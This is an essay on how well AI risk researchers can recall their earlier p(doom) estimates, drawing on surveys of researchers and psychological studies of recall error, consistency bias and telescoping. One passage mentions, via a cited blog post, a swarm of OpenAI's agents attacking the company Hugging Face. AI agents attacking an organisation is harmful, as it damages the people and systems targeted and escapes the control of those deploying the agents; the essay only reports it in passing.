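# How Well Researchers Can Recall Their Earlier Estimates of AI Risk

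## What is a researcher asked to remember, and why does it matter?

Many people who study the dangers of advanced AI give a probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They call this number p(doom), though the exact event varies from one question to the next. Suppose a researcher who joined the field in 2019 now says 30%. An interviewer asks what she would have said when she joined, and she answers 20%.

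It is not obvious what that 20% measures. The conversation involves three quantities, and the interviewer has heard only two of them. The 30% is her present estimate, X1. The 20% is her recalled estimate, R, the probability she now says she held in 2019. What the interviewer lacks is her recorded estimate, X0, a probability she gave in 2019 and that she or somebody else wrote down then. Recall error is the gap between the recalled number and the recorded one:

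recall error = R − X0

If a researcher recalls an estimate of 20% but an old questionnaire shows she answered 10%, her recall error is 20 − 10, or +10 percentage points, and she remembers being more worried than she said she was. If the questionnaire shows 28%, the error is −8 points. Without a record, she may be just as wrong, but nobody can calculate by how much. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing recalled and recorded p(doom) for the same people, so most of the evidence on the size of such errors has to come from other topics.

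Some researchers volunteer recalled estimates in public. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and added, "Two years ago it was ~20%." These figures imply a rise of at least sixty points in two years, which may well be right. But the quotation contains only his current estimate (X1) and his report of the earlier one (R), and it doesn't show whether he remembered the 20% or looked it up.

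The blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) provides more reliable evidence of a change in estimate. Its author had published an article just over a year earlier with the figure 3.38% in the title. Provided nobody has edited that title since, X0 is 3.38%, X1 is 17.42%, and neither figure relies on the author's memory.

### Three readings of the question

A researcher who joined the field in 2019 could interpret "What was your p(doom) when you joined?" in three ways. She could give the number she stated that year, the belief she held then, whether or not she put a number on it, or the number she now thinks the evidence of 2019 warranted. She can easily switch from one of these to another in the middle of an answer.

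A stated number and a belief can come apart quite badly. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a writer who works for an AI safety organisation describes the time before a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The writer then put p(doom) at 5 to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", and did not actually believe there was much chance of the more extreme scenarios. So what was this person's p(doom) before the attack? As a statement, 5 to 15%. As a belief, apparently something lower. (The account is itself a recollection, written after the event that changed the writer's mind, so the old disbelief may have grown in the telling.)

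Some people also hold more than one estimate at a time. The same book's website quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, giving a personal estimate of more than 50% in 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his estimate as 10 to 20%. The lower figure most likely takes into account the opinions of colleagues who worry less. If someone asks Hinton in 2034 what he thought ten years earlier, he could truthfully give either figure.

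Other people remember what they expected the future to look like, but no number. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes what its writer remembers believing in the autumn of 2018, when he started his PhD. DeepMind's game-playing programs, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, had shaped his idea of how human-level AI might arrive. He expected future systems to search explicitly through their options, as those programs did. This is a good answer to a question about belief, but turning it into a percentage would mean making a new estimate, based on a present-day sense of which percentages fit which expectations.

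The same author remarks that his views of 2018 "look a lot worse" than those of a colleague who started a PhD later. He is judging his old views with what he knows now, so his remark belongs with the question of what the evidence warranted. Our researcher may similarly think back to what people knew in 2019, decide that 20% would have been the sensible figure, and report it as her own estimate from that time.

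R − X0 is a clean measure of memory only if the researcher is trying to recall the number she stated. Suppose she wrote 5% on a form in 2019 because anything higher would have sounded eccentric, but privately feared something nearer 20%. If she says 20% when asked today, her recall error is +15 points even though she correctly remembers what she privately believed. Recall error can still test memory if a survey asks specifically for the number a person wrote on a particular form. If an interviewer asks loosely, the error will partly reflect memory and partly reflect that the person answered a different question.

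### Why anyone asks

People who work on AI risk tend to give high estimates of it. Researchers are usually asked to recall their earlier estimates because outsiders want to know how the numbers came to be high, more than because they are interested in any one person's history.

In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and several other organisations (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021). The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who answered gave median estimates of 20% and 30%. AI researchers in general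 give lower figures. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and found medians of 5% or 10% on their extinction questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The two surveys asked about different events, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the size of the gap, but few people in the field would dispute its direction.

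One explanation is selection, a difference in a group's average that comes from who joins and who stays. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to spend a career on it. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* (2023) compared such surveys to polling philosophers of religion, finding that most are theists, and concluding that most philosophers believe in God. The other explanation is within-person change, in which the same people raised their estimates after joining the field, perhaps because they studied the arguments, or perhaps because their colleagues already accepted them.

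If researchers arrive with an estimate of 30% and stay there, the high average reflects who joins the field more than how studying the problem changes a careful person's opinion. If they arrive at 5% and their estimates rise, the average might partly reflect the arguments, though it might also reflect the influence of colleagues.

Separating the two is simple if someone has collected the data in advance. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave an audience at Harvard the same anonymous questionnaire before and after an hour of talk, conversation and questions about the case that AI could wipe out humanity. Before the event 129 people filled it in, and 113 did so afterwards. The main analysis used only the 89 people who did both. Comparing all the first responses with all the second would have mixed up people who changed their minds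 with people who left early or skipped the first form.

Among the 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Thirty-five people changed their answer, 29 of them upwards. Because each person answered twice, we can see the change within individuals. Selection is also visible, since the typical attendee was already in the 40–60% bracket before the talk, while the median among AI researchers on a closely related question was 5%. (Kestin and Soares list other reasons for that gap, including an assumption they added to the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.) An hour-long talk is a poor model of seven years in a profession, and the speaker was Soares, who is president of MIRI. Still, recording each person's estimate both before and after is the design one would want for the class of 2019.

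It is mostly too late to track how the estimates of researchers who entered the field in 2019 have changed. Somebody would have had to ask them for a number then, keep their names, and find them again now, including those who had left the field. Without this kind of follow-up, even regular surveys are hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues found that the share of AI researchers giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Because these figures come from two groups of respondents, the fall could mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered.

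Bensinger had the same difficulty with one of his own predictions. In 2017 he guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would see a more than 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. In 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a chance that high in answer to a roughly similar question. He thought the shortfall partly reflected changes in the field since 2017 and also cast some doubt on his original guess, but there was no 2017 survey to check it against.

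Adding one question to the survey ("what would you have said when you joined?") gets a before and an after from every respondent in a single sitting, with little extra work and no advance planning. But the "before" is R, the estimate the respondent recalls, and the analysis needs X0, the estimate they held at the time.

### How the answer can go wrong

Psychologists have named two of the ways R and X0 may differ. Consistency bias is remembering past beliefs as closer to present ones than they were. Hindsight bias is remembering or judging an earlier prediction as closer to what one has since learned than it was. People can also make the opposite error and remember a change that never happened.

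The researcher in the earlier example estimates 30% now and remembers estimating 20% in 2019. If she wrote down 10% in 2019, her memory has moved halfway towards her present view, which is what consistency bias would look like. Hindsight bias could also produce that figure, if the AI systems she has seen since then make 10% seem too low for anyone to have believed. If she wrote down 30%, the ten-point rise she describes did not happen, and she may have inferred it by assuming that everybody has grown more worried since. The interviewer hears the same two numbers in every case. Which error dominates across the field also determines whether a survey based on recall will overstate the effect of selection or of changes of mind.

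### What the wording leaves open

The 30% and the 20% are often answers to different questions, though all of this assumes they answer the same one. In one version of their question, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what probability they put on advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is careful wording by the standards of the subject, but it includes no date, so one respondent may be thinking of 2040 and another of the next thousand years. Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether to assume that governments step in. And they will interpret "severe disempowerment" differently. A world in which humans live comfortably but decide nothing important might count for one researcher and not for another.

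Grace and colleagues asked other respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. This can naturally be read as a narrower event, since it excludes, for example, people deliberately using AI to kill everyone, so it should get lower answers. Yet 51% of respondents gave it more than a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader version. The difference is small and may be noise, but the narrower wording at least did not lower the answers as logic would suggest. Kestin and Soares borrowed the broader question but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

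The conditions vary even more outside surveys. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces two figures that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave in 2023: 20% that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Either could be taken as his p(doom). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of extinction risk from the recent debate. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, and the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams recalls in 2033 that he "was at 70%", he will have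 remembered the number but not the condition it depended on.

In the comments Bensinger collected, some respondents said their answers depended on how they read the question. One gave 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, but added that the answer might be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 96%, or perhaps 85% if a certain kind of carelessness by the deployers did not count as unintended. If the first respondent now remembered having said 15%, the recall error would be −35 points, even though 15% was a fair statement of the same opinion on the day of the survey. Many respondents also called their probabilities uncertain or unstable, or said they might have given different ones after more time on the question.

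## Was there ever a number to remember?

Suppose one researcher wrote "10%" on a form in 2019, while a colleague who had read the same arguments and was about as worried never put a number on it. If an interviewer asks them today for their p(doom) at the time, both will probably give a percentage, and the interviewer won't be able to tell from their answers which of them had a number to remember.

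Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps. People work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, form a judgement from what they find, and choose the answer that fits it best. *Respondent and Response Behavior in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig, 2022) takes these steps from earlier work by Tourangeau and colleagues. Sometimes the search turns up a judgement people have already made, and reporting that judgement is retrieval. Reconstruction means forming the judgement now, from whatever they can still remember. A researcher might use the books she was reading in 2019, how she explained her job to her parents, and whether she turned down better pay to take it.

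The colleague can only reconstruct an estimate, because she never recorded one in 2019. Her recorded estimate (X0) doesn't exist, whereas it would be missing if she had filled in a form and lost it. There is therefore nothing to subtract from the number she gives today. She did have a belief in 2019, and although nobody tried, a patient interviewer could perhaps have got a percentage out of her.

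Her reconstruction may still be useful. If she remembers telling people that AI catastrophe was a long shot that somebody ought to work on, her estimate was probably not 60%. Memories like this can rule out large parts of the scale, but they are much less useful for distinguishing 5% from 15%, a threefold difference in risk.

People who reconstruct an answer also draw on the question itself. *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (Schwarz and Sudman, 1994) includes an experiment in which German adults reported how much television they watched each day. Some chose from options running from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Others had options that began at "up to two and a half hours" and went past four and a half. In the group with the low options, 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the group with the high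 options. The sample was small (132 people), but the researchers found the same effect for other habits. In a related experiment, the effect largely disappeared when people first listed the programmes they had watched that week or looked through a programme guide.

By analogy, researchers might report lower past p(doom) estimates when a survey's highest answer option is "more than 10%" than when it is "more than 90%". The effect should be largest among people who never had a number.

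### How long people remember their own answers

*Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) tested how well people remember numbers they had actually given in a survey four months earlier. The participants belonged to the German Internet Panel, a random sample of the German population that answers an online questionnaire every two months. In November 2018, each person answered two questions about the environment on a scale from 0 to 10, and was randomly assigned questions about beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. In March 2019, they saw the same questions again and were asked whether they remembered their answers. Those who said yes repeated the answer, and those who said no gave their best estimate of it.

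The belief questions are the closest thing here to p(doom), because people answered them with a likelihood. In one, people rated how likely they thought it was that they could help save the environment by buying environmentally friendly products, from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely".

When 3,809 people each recalled two of their answers, 29% of the recalled answers matched the originals exactly. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, had earlier asked about half of the panel the same memory questions at the end of the November survey, about 20 minutes after the original answers, and 61% matched.

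| | After about 20 minutes | After about four months |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all questions | 61% | 29% |
| Beliefs | 53% | 27% |
| Attitudes | 64% | 32% |
| Behaviour | 65% | 29% |
| Said they remembered | 84% | 31% |
| Exact match, if they said they remembered | 64% | 34% |
| Exact match, if they said they did not | 44% | 27% |

People matched their belief answers least often at both intervals. This is mildly discouraging for p(doom), though the differences at four months are small.

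The last row of the table shows that people who said they had forgotten their earlier answer were still right 27% of the time, compared with the 9% expected from picking at random among eleven points. Most of them were probably not picking at random. Someone who still thinks roughly what she thought in November can often give the same answer based on her current opinion, without remembering the old one.

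Both studies therefore use the people who said they had forgotten as a baseline for lucky guesses and unchanged opinions. Subtracting the baseline from the success rate of those who said they remembered gives a rough measure of memory itself:

- after 20 minutes, 64% − 44% = 20 percentage points
- after four months, 34% − 27% = 7 percentage points

After four months, people claimed to remember only 31% of their answers, so the 7-point gap means that about 2 in every 100 answers were right because somebody remembered them. The four-month gap was wider for beliefs (34% against 23%) because people who had forgotten a belief answer guessed it less accurately.

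The subtraction is an imperfect measure because people decide for themselves which group they belong to. Those who had chosen 0 or 10 were more likely both to say they remembered and to be right. After Rettig and Struminskaya adjusted for this and other differences, including people's certainty, those who said they remembered were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to give an exact match. But certainty comes partly from real memory, so adjusting for it probably removes some of the effect of memory that they were trying to isolate.

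An exact match is also a strict test. People who gave a best estimate were most often wrong by a single point, and the old and recalled answers agreed moderately well overall. But people who said they remembered were slightly more likely than the guessers to miss by five points or more. Perhaps guessers stay close to their present opinion, while someone who confidently remembers the wrong answer could be off by any amount. Either way, a researcher who says she distinctly remembers being at 20% deserves only a little more credence than one who is guessing.

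Rettig and Struminskaya welcome this forgetting because they want to ask people the same question repeatedly without the old answer influencing the new one. They conclude that four months is long enough for most purposes. But anyone collecting recalled p(doom) needs people to remember their earlier answers.

How far this finding applies to AI risk researchers is debatable. An answer about shopping is easy to forget after 20 minutes of questions about other things. A researcher may have argued about her p(doom) for an entire evening, and extreme or often-repeated numbers should be easier to remember. But she has to remember hers over seven years, and her opinion may well have changed in that time. If it has, she can't reliably work out her old estimate from her current opinion, which is how panel members who had forgotten their answers still got them right 27% of the time.

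Repetition also makes recall harder to interpret. People who had correctly recalled an answer in November were more likely to recall it correctly again in March, but Rettig and Struminskaya could not tell whether these people were remembering the original answer or repeating it in November. Similarly, a researcher who has mentioned her early 10% estimate at a dozen conferences may be remembering the last time she mentioned it. If she got the figure wrong the first time, she may have repeated the mistake ever since.

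### When did she join?

A researcher also has to know which moment the interviewer means. "When you joined the field" could refer to the first book she read about AI risk, her first course, her first grant or her first job, and these can be years apart. Suppose she put the risk at 2% when she read the book in 2015, at 15% when she started work in 2019, and at 30% now. Her estimate has risen by 15 points since she started work and by 28 points since she read the book.

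Whether the 13 points she added between reading the book and starting the job count as selection or within-person change depends on what "joining the field" means. If it means reading the book, she changed her mind inside the field, but if it means starting the job, the increase came before she arrived and helps to explain why the field attracts worried people. Two researchers with identical histories and perfect memories could therefore give answers that support opposite explanations, because they define joining differently.

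Even after she settles on a meaning, she may get the date wrong. Survey researchers call systematic errors of this kind telescoping. In forward telescoping, people date an event more recently than it happened, and in backward telescoping they date it too far back.

In the collection edited by Schwarz and Sudman, Bradburn, Huttenlocher and Hedges explain how forward telescoping can arise even if memory for dates is unbiased. They assume that people's sense of when something happened is right on average but grows vaguer with time. In a study they cite, Baddeley and colleagues asked people when they had last come to the laboratory. The standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, grew by 19 days for every 100 days since the visit.

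Suppose a survey asks about visits to the doctor in the past 30 days. Some people went 31 days ago, and if the standard deviation of their remembered dates is 11 days, about 46% of them will place the visit inside the period and wrongly report it. Others went 29 days ago. Their memories are slightly more precise, with a standard deviation of 9 days, so about 45% of them will place the visit outside the period and wrongly leave it out. People therefore wrongly report slightly more visits than they leave out. Added up over all the earlier days on which people saw a doctor, these small differences make the survey count too many visits.

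Rounding also shifts reported dates toward the present. People who are unsure of a date tend to answer with a familiar interval such as 10, 14, 21 or 30 days, and the gaps between these widen as they go back. Someone rounding to the nearest will say "14 days" for anything from 12 to 17.5 days, which shortens more intervals than it lengthens. People also seem to assume limits that nobody has stated. When researchers asked 629 people how long ago an interviewer had visited them, only 3 gave an answer of more than 60 days, although 37 of the visits were that old.

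These examples span days and weeks, but a career in AI safety spans years. In the experiments in *Memory for time* (2006), participants dated recent news events slightly too early and remote ones much too late. If the same holds for events in people's careers, those who entered the field long ago should tend to date their entry too late.

The best comparison for "when did you first get involved?" may be other personal firsts. *Errors in Recall of Age at First Sex* (Liang and Chikritzhs, 2013) used data from an American study that asked teenagers in 1994–95 when they first had sex, and asked them again at least 12 years later. Among the 1,337 people who answered both times, the age recalled later was on average 0.36 years higher. This average is small because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Men whose teenage answers put them in the youngest quarter later gave an age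 almost three years higher, and men in the oldest quarter gave one nearly a year lower. Women showed the same pattern with smaller errors. Some of this pattern would appear even if the adults remembered perfectly, because someone who wrongly reported an unusually early age as a teenager and later gave the true one would seem to have misremembered.

For AI risk, the pattern would mean that pioneers date their entry too late and newcomers date theirs too early, with both moving toward the typical date. The date of a first job is fairly safe from this error because it is on a CV, but hardly anyone has a record of the week they first took AI risk seriously.

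A researcher who misdates the start of her career can still report her starting estimate accurately if she remembers her first job and what she thought then. Mistaking an estimate from a later conversation for her first one is more serious. If her worry was rising, she will then report too high a starting point and too small a change.

### Which catastrophe was it?

A researcher may also remember a number correctly but attach it to the wrong question. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave one probability that most humans would die and another that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future. The two differ by 26 percentage points, so if he confused them, his recalled estimate would be off by that much.

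Conditions are just as easy to lose. Suppose a researcher in 2019 thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and a 40% chance of catastrophe by that date if it arrived. Ignoring catastrophes from weaker systems, her overall estimate was:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%

If she later remembers the 40% but not the condition attached to it, she will recall a p(doom) twice as high as the one she held. Forgetting a time limit can cause a similar error, since the chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2040 and may be much higher.

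Even for plainer events, a change in a question's wording can look like a failure of memory. In the American study, interviewers asked teenagers about "sexual intercourse" and asked the same people as adults about "vaginal intercourse". Liang and Chikritzhs suspect that some of the younger participants understood "sexual intercourse" more broadly. Someone whose two answers disagree may have remembered correctly both times. The term "existential catastrophe" is even more open to interpretation.

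### A correct number in the wrong place

A researcher can recall an estimate that comes from the wrong year and also answers a different question. Suppose our researcher wrote 5% on a form during her first week at work in 2019, when asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. At a workshop in 2021, she wrote 20% for the probability that AI leaves the future drastically worse than it could have been, with no time limit. In 2026, an interviewer asks what chance of extinction by 2100 she would have given when she joined. She clearly remembers writing 20%, so she gives that as her answer.

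She is right about the number. Her recall error is nevertheless 20 − 5 = +15 percentage points. To see where it comes from, we need two further figures, the answers she would have given if each form had included the other question:

| | Extinction by 2100 | Future drastically worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, first week at work | 5% (written down) | 14% (nobody asked) |
| 2021, workshop | 8% (nobody asked) | 20% (written down) |

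Moving from the 2019 form to the 2021 workshop while keeping the extinction question adds 3 points, and then changing the question adds 12. Changing the question first adds 9 points, and then moving to 2021 adds 6. The total is 15 points in either order, so even with all four estimates there is no single correct way to divide the difference between the date and the wording. In practice nobody has all four, because she never formed two of them.

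The mistake also changes how much her estimate appears to have risen. If she now puts extinction by 2100 at 30%, her recollection implies a rise of 10 points since she joined, but her two answers to that question are 25 points apart. Remembering the wrong estimate can also produce the right number by coincidence. If she had remembered a 5% that she wrote in 2022 for extinction within ten years, her recall error would have been zero, and the interviewer would have credited her with remembering a form she had forgotten.

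## Do remembered beliefs drift toward present ones?

If a researcher wrote 10% in 2019, says 30% now and recalls having written 20%, her present opinion may have shifted her memory, which would be consistency bias. But the ten-point error could also be random, and we can't tell which from one person's answer.

Psychologists therefore collect all three numbers from many people. They ask whether, among people who once gave the same answer, those who are more worried now also remember having been more worried. The standard test is a regression, a calculation that finds the weights that best predict people's recalled estimates from their recorded and present ones:

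R = a + b·X0 + c·X1

The coefficient b measures how much people's recalled estimates depend on their original ones. If two people agree today but their recorded estimates were 10 points apart, their recalled estimates will differ by 10 × b points on average. The coefficient c measures how much recalled estimates depend on present ones. If two people once gave the same estimate but are now 10 points apart, their recalled estimates will differ by 10 × c points on average. The constant a shifts everyone's recalled estimate by the same amount.

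Here is what the researcher would recall under four simple patterns:

| | a | b | c | She recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Pure projection of the present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| Equal pull from past and present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Projection, minus an assumed rise of 10 points | −10 | 0 | 1 | 20% |

The last two patterns give the same answer for her but different answers for a colleague who said 30% in 2019 and still says 30%. With equal pull, he correctly recalls 30%. If he instead starts from his present view and assumes he has grown ten points more worried, he recalls 20%.

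Consistency bias appears in the regression as a value of c above zero. The test only works if some people have changed their minds, since otherwise perfect recall and pure projection would produce the same answers. Noise in the original answers can also lower b and raise c even when people remember accurately, so experiments that deliberately change people's opinions are especially useful.

### Changing people's minds on purpose

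In an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), high school students gave their opinions on several social issues, including whether to bus pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later (PsyBlog, *Our Secret Attitude Changes*), each student joined a small discussion among people who shared their view of busing (Wolfe and Williams, 2018, *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*). One member was secretly working with the experimenters and argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move toward his position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to the ones they had first given.

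Views on busing partly reflect what people want, whereas Wolfe and Williams tested beliefs, which they define as judgements about whether something is true. Their study is therefore a closer match for p(doom). At the start of a semester, American undergraduates rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Wolfe and Williams invited only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read a randomly assigned text of about 1,900 words on the research, which argued either for or against spanking. They then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and on a new one circled the number they thought they had chosen at the start of the semester. Another 117 students did a second, very similar experiment.

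In the averages below, 1 is the most extreme version of a student's original view and 9 is the opposite extreme:

| | Before reading | After reading | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second experiment, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second experiment, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

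In both experiments, students who read an opposing text changed their answer by about 1.8 points and misremembered their old answer by about 1.3 points toward their new one, or three quarters of the change. This probably overstates how much present beliefs affect memory, because people chosen for their extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, whatever they read in between. Even the students who read a supporting text drifted a little toward the middle.

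Those students provide a baseline. In the first experiment, the opposing text moved beliefs by 1.37 points more than the supporting text did, and moved recollections by 0.93 points more. In the second, the figures were 1.42 and 0.88. Dividing the effect on recollection by the effect on belief gives:

- first experiment: 0.93 / 1.37 ≈ 0.68
- second experiment: 0.88 / 1.42 ≈ 0.62

For every point the opposing text shifted students' beliefs, it shifted their memory of their earlier beliefs by roughly two thirds of a point, which is an estimate of c. Because students were randomly assigned a text, noise in the old answers should have affected both groups about equally. The calculation assumes that the text altered recollections only by altering beliefs, but Wolfe and Williams found no sign that it altered them in any other way.

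The students had just written down their present belief, which may have influenced their memory of the old one. In a later study, Wolfe and Williams varied the order of the two questions and report that it made no difference to either answer.

They also tested whether students who took in the text better were more aware of having changed their minds. How well students recognised sentences from the text, answered questions about it or listed its evidence did not predict how accurately they recalled their old beliefs. Understanding an argument well doesn't seem to help people notice that it has persuaded them.

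The students may have had little to remember, though. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as the topic partly because most undergraduates have no children and no firm view on it. They also suggest that some students may have formed their original belief while filling in the questionnaire. Someone who chose a career because of a belief might remember that belief better.

### The 2016 election

People are more likely to have held firm opinions about the candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. For *From Primary to Presidency*, Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023) recruited 602 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In May 2016, participants rated Donald Trump, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). Just before the election in November, 414 of them rated the candidates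 again and tried to recall their May ratings. In January 2017, 329 rated the candidates once more and tried to recall their pre-election ratings.

Grady and colleagues fitted essentially the regression described above. For ratings of Clinton, b was 0.36 and c was 0.54. With these coefficients, two people who gave Clinton the same rating in May but were 10 points apart in November would remember their May ratings as about 5 points apart. Two people who agreed in November but had been 10 points apart in May would remember a difference of less than 4 points. For all four candidates, the present rating predicted the recalled rating better than the original one did. The gap was largest for Cruz, with a b of 0.27 and a c of 0.65. The January survey produced much the same results, although the difference between the two coefficients was no longer statistically significant for Trump.

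Democrats who had not supported Clinton in the primary rated her 42 on average in May and 51 in November. In November, they remembered their May rating as 47, so they recalled a little under half of the increase. This average was off by only about five points, and no other group defined by party and primary vote was further off in recalling its May ratings of Clinton or Trump. Individual errors were often larger but partly cancelled out in the average. A high c produces only small errors in people whose opinions have hardly changed.

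In January, Grady and colleagues explained to participants how present attitudes can distort memories of past ones, and asked whether this might have affected their own answers. Only 24% said it might have, and that figure includes people who said they had no idea. One participant, whose rating of Trump or Clinton had changed by more than 30 points, replied that he or she felt the same way now as then.

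People who accepted the possibility were somewhat less drawn toward their present ratings when recalling their May ratings, but not when recalling their November ones. The more accurate people thought their memories of May were, the more closely those memories followed their present ratings, though this effect was small. This may be because present opinions come to mind so easily that they feel like memories.

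Participants always gave their current ratings just before trying to recall their old ones, and Grady and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the recalled ratings. Order made no difference in the later study by Wolfe and Williams, but participants in that study didn't use the same 0-to-100 slider for the same four politicians in both tasks, as Grady's did. Some of the 0.54 may therefore be due to the questionnaire's design.

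### Recalling opinions from ten years ago

For a researcher who joined the field in 2019, the most comparable recall periods come from panel studies that ask people about their opinions of many years earlier. Wolfe and Williams cite Markus's *Stability and change in political attitudes* (1986) as finding the same kind of bias in recalled political opinions. *Measuring Once Twice* (Jaspers, Lubbers and De Graaf, 2009) compared what people said in 1995 about euthanasia, homosexuality and the presence of migrants with what the same people recalled in 2006. It found a strong consistency bias, and the recalled answers also gave a distorted picture of how opinion in the whole group had changed. People who said they were more certain remembered better, but almost no other group did.

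That exception seems to conflict with the election study, in which confident people relied more on their present views when recalling earlier ones. Both findings could be true if certainty partly reflects a stable opinion, because people who haven't changed their minds can be both certain and right about what they used to think. Certainty would then be least useful for judging the memories of people who have changed their minds, whose memories matter most for measuring change.

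Jaspers and colleagues also found that few results differed significantly when they used the recalled attitudes instead of the original ones in statistical models of cause and effect. Memories can preserve the differences between groups if each group's memories are wrong by similar amounts. A survey of AI researchers might therefore correctly find that one group started out more worried than another, even if it got both groups' initial level of worry wrong.

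*Recalling Attitudes* (Smith, 1982) used the General Social Survey, a large interview survey of American adults, to see how well people in 1982 could report the opinions they had held in 1972. Smith had no 1972 interviews with the same people, so he could compare only group percentages, after adjusting the 1982 sample to match the birth years of people who were adults in 1972.

People's accounts of their past views closely matched their present ones. About 92% gave the same answer on school busing for 1972 as for 1982, and 93% did so on whether to ban interracial marriage. When the survey had asked people for their current opinions twice, four to six weeks apart, only about 86% gave the same answer both times on each subject. Opinions are unlikely to vary more over a month than over a decade. Smith concluded that many people were projecting their present opinions backwards, though hearing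 the two questions one after the other may have encouraged this.

Not all of the remaining errors made remembered opinions more like present ones. In 1972, 39% of white respondents favoured laws against interracial marriage. In the adjusted 1982 sample, 41% favoured them, but 47% remembered having favoured them ten years earlier, so present opinions were a better guide to the past than memories were. Americans were less hostile to communism in the early 1970s than in 1982, but people in 1982 remembered having been more hostile. The share who remembered considering communism the worst form of government was 26.5 percentage points too high. Smith suggests they may have been thinking of the fierce anti-communism of the early 1950s.

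Most people in a group can report their present opinions as their past ones while the group's average recollection errs in the opposite direction. A minority who all misremember in the same direction can determine whether that average is too high or too low.

### Errors without a direction

Smith also reviewed earlier research and found it divided on whether recalled attitudes are biased. In one study he describes, Wenar and Coulter (1962) asked 25 mothers how they had cared for their children three to six years earlier and what their attitudes had been then. The mothers' answers were often inconsistent with their original ones, especially on emotional subjects, but showed no bias.

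Errors like these could come from opinions that were never very stable. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe political scientist Philip Converse's finding that individuals' answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time. He called these "non-attitudes". Someone whose answers vary like this will often fail to reproduce an old one, even when trying honestly, and there is no reason to expect the errors to lean in any particular direction.

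An average error of zero doesn't rule out consistency bias. Suppose one researcher's estimate has risen from 20% to 40% and another's has fallen from 40% to 20%, and both recall 30%. Their recall errors are +10 and −10 points, which average out to zero, even though each memory has shifted halfway toward the present estimate. To detect this, a study has to check whether each person's error is in the same direction as their change in belief. A study of 25 mothers would also be unlikely to detect anything but a large bias. The older research gives good reason to expect a lot of random error in recalled estimates, but only weak reason to think there is no consistency bias as well.

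### Why people remember votes better

A vote is a single act on a known date with few possible answers, and people remember it fairly well. The polling company YouGov studied about 17,000 Americans who reported their vote immediately after the 2020 presidential election and later answered the same question at least once more. After two years, 98% of Biden voters and 97% of Trump voters gave the same answer. In the weeks before the 2024 election, 77% and 74% did.

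People's reports of how they had voted stayed very consistent for about three years, then became less so as the next campaign got under way. People who had voted against the party they identified with, or who identified with neither party, were much less consistent than people whose vote matched their party. This pattern doesn't look like steady forgetting, and time probably matters less here than whether something has given people a reason to think of themselves differently.

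Recall can be accurate overall but much poorer among people who have changed their position. *The Accuracy of Recalled Previous Voting* (Waldahl and Aardal, 2000) used Norwegian surveys that interviewed people after one parliamentary election and again after the next, four years later. Between 1977 and 1993, about 20% misreported what they had done at the earlier election, rising to nearly 30% for the 1993 and 1997 elections. People who had stayed with the same party usually recalled correctly. Among those who had switched parties, about 40% were wrong, and around 70% of these errors favoured their present party.

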